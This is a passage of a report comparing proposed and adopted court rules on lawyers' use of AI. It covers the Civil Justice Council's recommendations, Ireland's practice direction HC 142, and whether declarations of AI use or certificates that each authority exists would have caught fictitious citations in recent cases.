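People can declare only the AI use they know about, and many now use AI without noticing. Once most lawyers use AI for something, nearly every document will carry a declaration, so declarations will do little to help judges decide which documents to check. Lawyers may also worry that a judge will read a declared document more sceptically, which gives less scrupulous lawyers a reason not to declare their AI use.

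A certificate avoids these difficulties because it concerns the authorities, and a lawyer can confirm that a case exists without knowing whether it came from a chatbot, a client, a blog or an old template. *Ayinde* already requires lawyers to check their authorities, so those who do this properly would only have to add a signature. The main drawback is that a certificate can become standard wording that people sign without reading. In both *Ndaryiyumvire* and *Munir*, a member of staff had signed a form on behalf of the solicitor.

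Some courts combine the two. In New South Wales, anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must verify in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. This certificate is demanding, but it is required only if AI was used, so a lawyer who does not realise that AI was used will not know to provide it.

### The Civil Justice Council's interim proposals

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) is a statutory body that keeps the civil justice system under review and can recommend rules but not make them. In January 2025, five months before the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde*, it agreed to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Sir Colin Birss chaired the group, which included representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society.

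In its interim report of 17 February 2026, the group proposed no new rule for skeleton arguments or statements of case (the documents that set out each side's claim or defence), provided the document bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

The group thought it would soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, because developers are building it into ordinary legal software. It also feared that declarations would raise more questions for the courts and cause delay. Someone would have to define which uses must be declared. The members saw no need to cover spell-checking or transcription, but they disagreed about whether AI legal research software should concern them. Newton blamed this kind of software for his two fictitious cases.

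The interim report also describes Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including the particulars of a claim. The SRA regulates the firm and required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards. This example supports the group's approach, because Garfield's use of AI is publicly known and the court would learn nothing from a declaration. If the court has the name of an accountable solicitor, it knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

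However, putting a lawyer's name on a document does not ensure that anyone checks it. A name on the grounds would have saved the Upper Tribunal one order in *Munir*, where nobody had signed them. In *Rodney*, the skeleton argument carried a solicitor's name, but she denied any part in it. The CJC's condition will have little effect unless the named lawyer has actively accepted responsibility.

### What the consultation asked, and what people answered

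On 30 June the working group published an update on the responses. It reported a strong consensus that existing professional duties are sufficient for statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The group concluded that these documents currently needed no further formal requirements "relating specifically to AI", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

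This is weaker evidence against certificates than it may seem. For these documents, the group consulted on a declaration that the lawyer had used AI, not on a certificate that applies whatever tool the lawyer used, although its survey of other countries had mentioned the verification rules in New South Wales and Pennsylvania. People who preferred existing duties to a declaration might have answered differently if they had also been offered the Upper Tribunal's certificate, which is not specific to AI.

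The Law Society wanted the SRA to review its code of conduct and issue clear guidance on AI in court documents, and the courts service to produce something "simple and accessible", according to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*. It also urged ministers to consult the public on AI across the justice system.

Other respondents asked for guidance on litigants in person, who were outside the group's remit. The interim report had called regulating their use of AI particularly difficult, partly because discouraging it could reduce access to justice. The group reached no conclusion. It thought a declaration might at least alert the court to possible fictitious authorities, though litigants might ignore the requirement.

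### The final report

The CJC's final report of 29 October 2026, *Use of AI for the Preparation of Court Documents*, kept the same position on legal argument. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports the group's view that regulation should start with lawyers and their professional regulators. The group made 15 recommendations but did not recommend a general declaration of AI use for statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents. It also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The group had worried in its interim report that naming the tool might appear to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

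Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the group also did not want parties to have to ask the court's permission before using AI. In February it had thought that a rule providing for applications for permission might help.

The main proposal is a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would write it. The direction would take a risk-based approach to AI and do three practical things:

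- bring together and clarify what the courts already expect of lawyers on accuracy, verification and responsibility
- explain the existing penalties for misusing AI
- give guidance on particular tasks, such as preparing witness statements and possibly disclosure, the process of giving the other side relevant documents

Most of this would restate *Ayinde*, but that could still be useful because a solicitor preparing an application is more likely to consult a practice direction than to have read a particular High Court judgment. The committee could also clarify what verification requires by including a certificate for authorities, though the published accounts do not mention one.

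The group also wanted the regulators and the Legal Services Board, which oversees them, to explore joint guidance and to cover responsible AI use in professional training. Compulsory training could do more than further published guidance, because it would reach people who never look for guidance.

The group recommended that the CJC and the rule committee consider guidance on litigants in person "as a matter of urgency". This may be the most important of the 15 recommendations, because litigants in person account for most of Lee's UK list and the CJC's work has so far produced no proposed rule for their legal arguments.

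Witness statements and expert reports raise a different problem because they are evidence. The group recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, so that the evidence stays in their own words. Experts would disclose any such use of AI in enough detail for others to test their evidence. One judge has already told experts to be open about AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Witness statements can also cite law, and the false citations in *Al-Haroun* were in witness statements. The proposed declaration could have covered Mr Al-Haroun's own statement, but a solicitor's statement would be exempt unless the solicitor gave it as a witness of fact.

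The group stressed that its witness declaration is about the result of using AI, whatever the tool. The same reasoning suggests a certificate for legal argument, where the result that matters is whether the authorities are real and support the argument.

### Ireland's practice direction

Ireland, another common law country, already has rules for AI in court documents. The President of its High Court issued practice direction HC 142 on 29 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142*, it applies to documents prepared after that date, even in older cases. The Courts Service's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* confirms that a similar direction for the Irish Court of Appeal, CA 16, took effect on the same day.

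The directions cover everyone who presents documents to these courts, with or without a lawyer. Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts* describes two main duties, to verify AI material and to disclose the use of AI if the court asks. According to Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI*, earlier guidance from the Irish Court of Appeal appeared to require parties to tell the court and each other about AI research without being asked. The new direction does not require this for most documents, according to the law firm Beauchamps.

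Anyone who breaches HC 142 may have to pay costs or lose the claim, and the court may refer a lawyer to the Legal Services Regulatory Authority, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*. English courts have similar powers. The main difference is that the Irish direction puts the duties and penalties in one document that also binds litigants in person. The CJC has not yet proposed going that far.

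HC 142 requires witnesses to declare in affidavits and witness statements that nobody used generative AI to produce the substance of their evidence, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026) gives the full text. The CJC's working group had proposed almost identical wording in February, so a version of the English proposal came into force in Ireland first.

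Disclosure on request is a sensible compromise for legal argument. Singapore's guidance and the official guidance for judges in England and Wales take a similar approach. This approach spares the courts thousands of routine declarations, but a judge has to suspect something before asking, and the answer may not be helpful. In *Elden*, the accountants at first neither confirmed nor denied using AI. The First-tier Tribunal counted this as a failure to co-operate and said that a straightforward answer "would not be difficult".

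### Two kinds of certificate

The Upper Tribunal and the judge in *Elden* both used certification, but for different purposes. As a routine precaution, every lawyer who starts an immigration judicial review in the Upper Tribunal signs a certificate covering each authority's existence, citation and relevance. Judge Allatt's conditions in *Elden*, which included attaching every judgment in full, applied to one party because its accountants had already filed misleading summaries.

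*Elden* also shows the limits of a signature. All the cases the judge examined were real, so the accountants could truthfully have certified that the cases existed. They might even have certified that the cases supported their argument, because they insisted after the hearing that their summaries were accurate. A requirement for a working citation might have exposed that they had dated *Hok* to 2011 instead of 2012, but correcting the year would not have corrected their summary of the case.

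Attaching the judgment is a stronger safeguard against that kind of confidence. The keyword summary on the first page of *Hok* shows that the case is about penalties for late payroll returns, so anyone who opened the document to attach it could have noticed.

Requiring copies of the cited judgments in every case would be excessive. Bandla cited 53 real authorities, and printing or uploading all of them would burden both sides and the judge, who may already know many of them. It seems better to require a certificate routinely and impose the *Elden* conditions only on people whose citations have already proved unreliable. The argument for attaching judgments from the start is stronger for litigants in person, because they usually cite fewer cases.

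### What each rule would have caught

The table gives a rough test of the proposed rules against the cases on record, on the assumption that people answer a declaration honestly and look up each authority before certifying that it exists.

| Case | Declaration of AI use | Certificate that each authority exists |
|---|---|---|
| *UK* (*Horleston*) | No help, because the adviser did not know that AI was involved | Would have caught it |
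| *Ayinde* | No help on the barrister's account, because she denied using AI | Would have caught all five cases |
| *Al-Haroun* | Would have helped only if the solicitor had asked his client | Would have caught the 18 non-existent cases |
| *MS (Bangladesh)* | Might have prompted the first judge to check | Would have caught it |
| *Cork* | Might have helped if the junior solicitor had made it | Would have caught it only if it covered rules as well as cases, and letters to the court |
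| *Rodney* | Might have prompted someone to check | No help, because the cases exist; a check of the citation numbers would have caught some errors |
| *Elden* | Might have prompted someone to check | No help, because the cases exist |
| *Harber* | No help, because she said that the cases came from a friend | Would have caught all nine, if the form had told her where to look |

The certificate works better against fictitious cases, including those where nobody knew AI had been used. A declaration has some advantage with real cases that do not support the point they are cited for, because it may make a reader suspicious of the whole document. The Upper Tribunal's certificate reduces that advantage by also covering the citation and what the case supports. Its wording does not expressly cover a letter to the court like the one in *Cork*.

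The assumption that people would check honestly is generous, because some of them would have signed a certificate without checking. Nor would a certificate have stopped a deliberate deception like Hyman's. But a lawyer who signed one without checking would find it harder to claim afterwards that they had honestly believed the case was real.

### The position in December 2026

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
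|---|---|---|
| Duty to check authorities, as stated in *Ayinde* | Lawyers | In force |
| Upper Tribunal's certificate for authorities | Lawyers starting immigration judicial reviews there | In force |
| Conditions like those in *Elden* | A party whom a judge orders to comply | Ordered in individual cases |
| Practice direction on AI | Lawyers in the civil courts | Recommended |
| Declarations about AI in evidence | Witnesses of fact and experts in the civil courts | Recommended |
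| Guidance on using AI | Litigants in person in the civil courts | Recommended for urgent consideration |
| Page limit | Litigants in person | Proposed by Birss |
| HC 142 and CA 16 | Everyone filing documents in the Irish High Court and Court of Appeal | In force in Ireland |

Even if the rule committee adopts everything the CJC recommended, the changes will not apply to the tribunals, which account for most of the entries on Lee's list. Tribunals have their own rules and are not governed by the Civil Procedure Rules. An employment or tax tribunal that wants a certificate for authorities will have to introduce its own, as the Upper Tribunal's immigration judges did.
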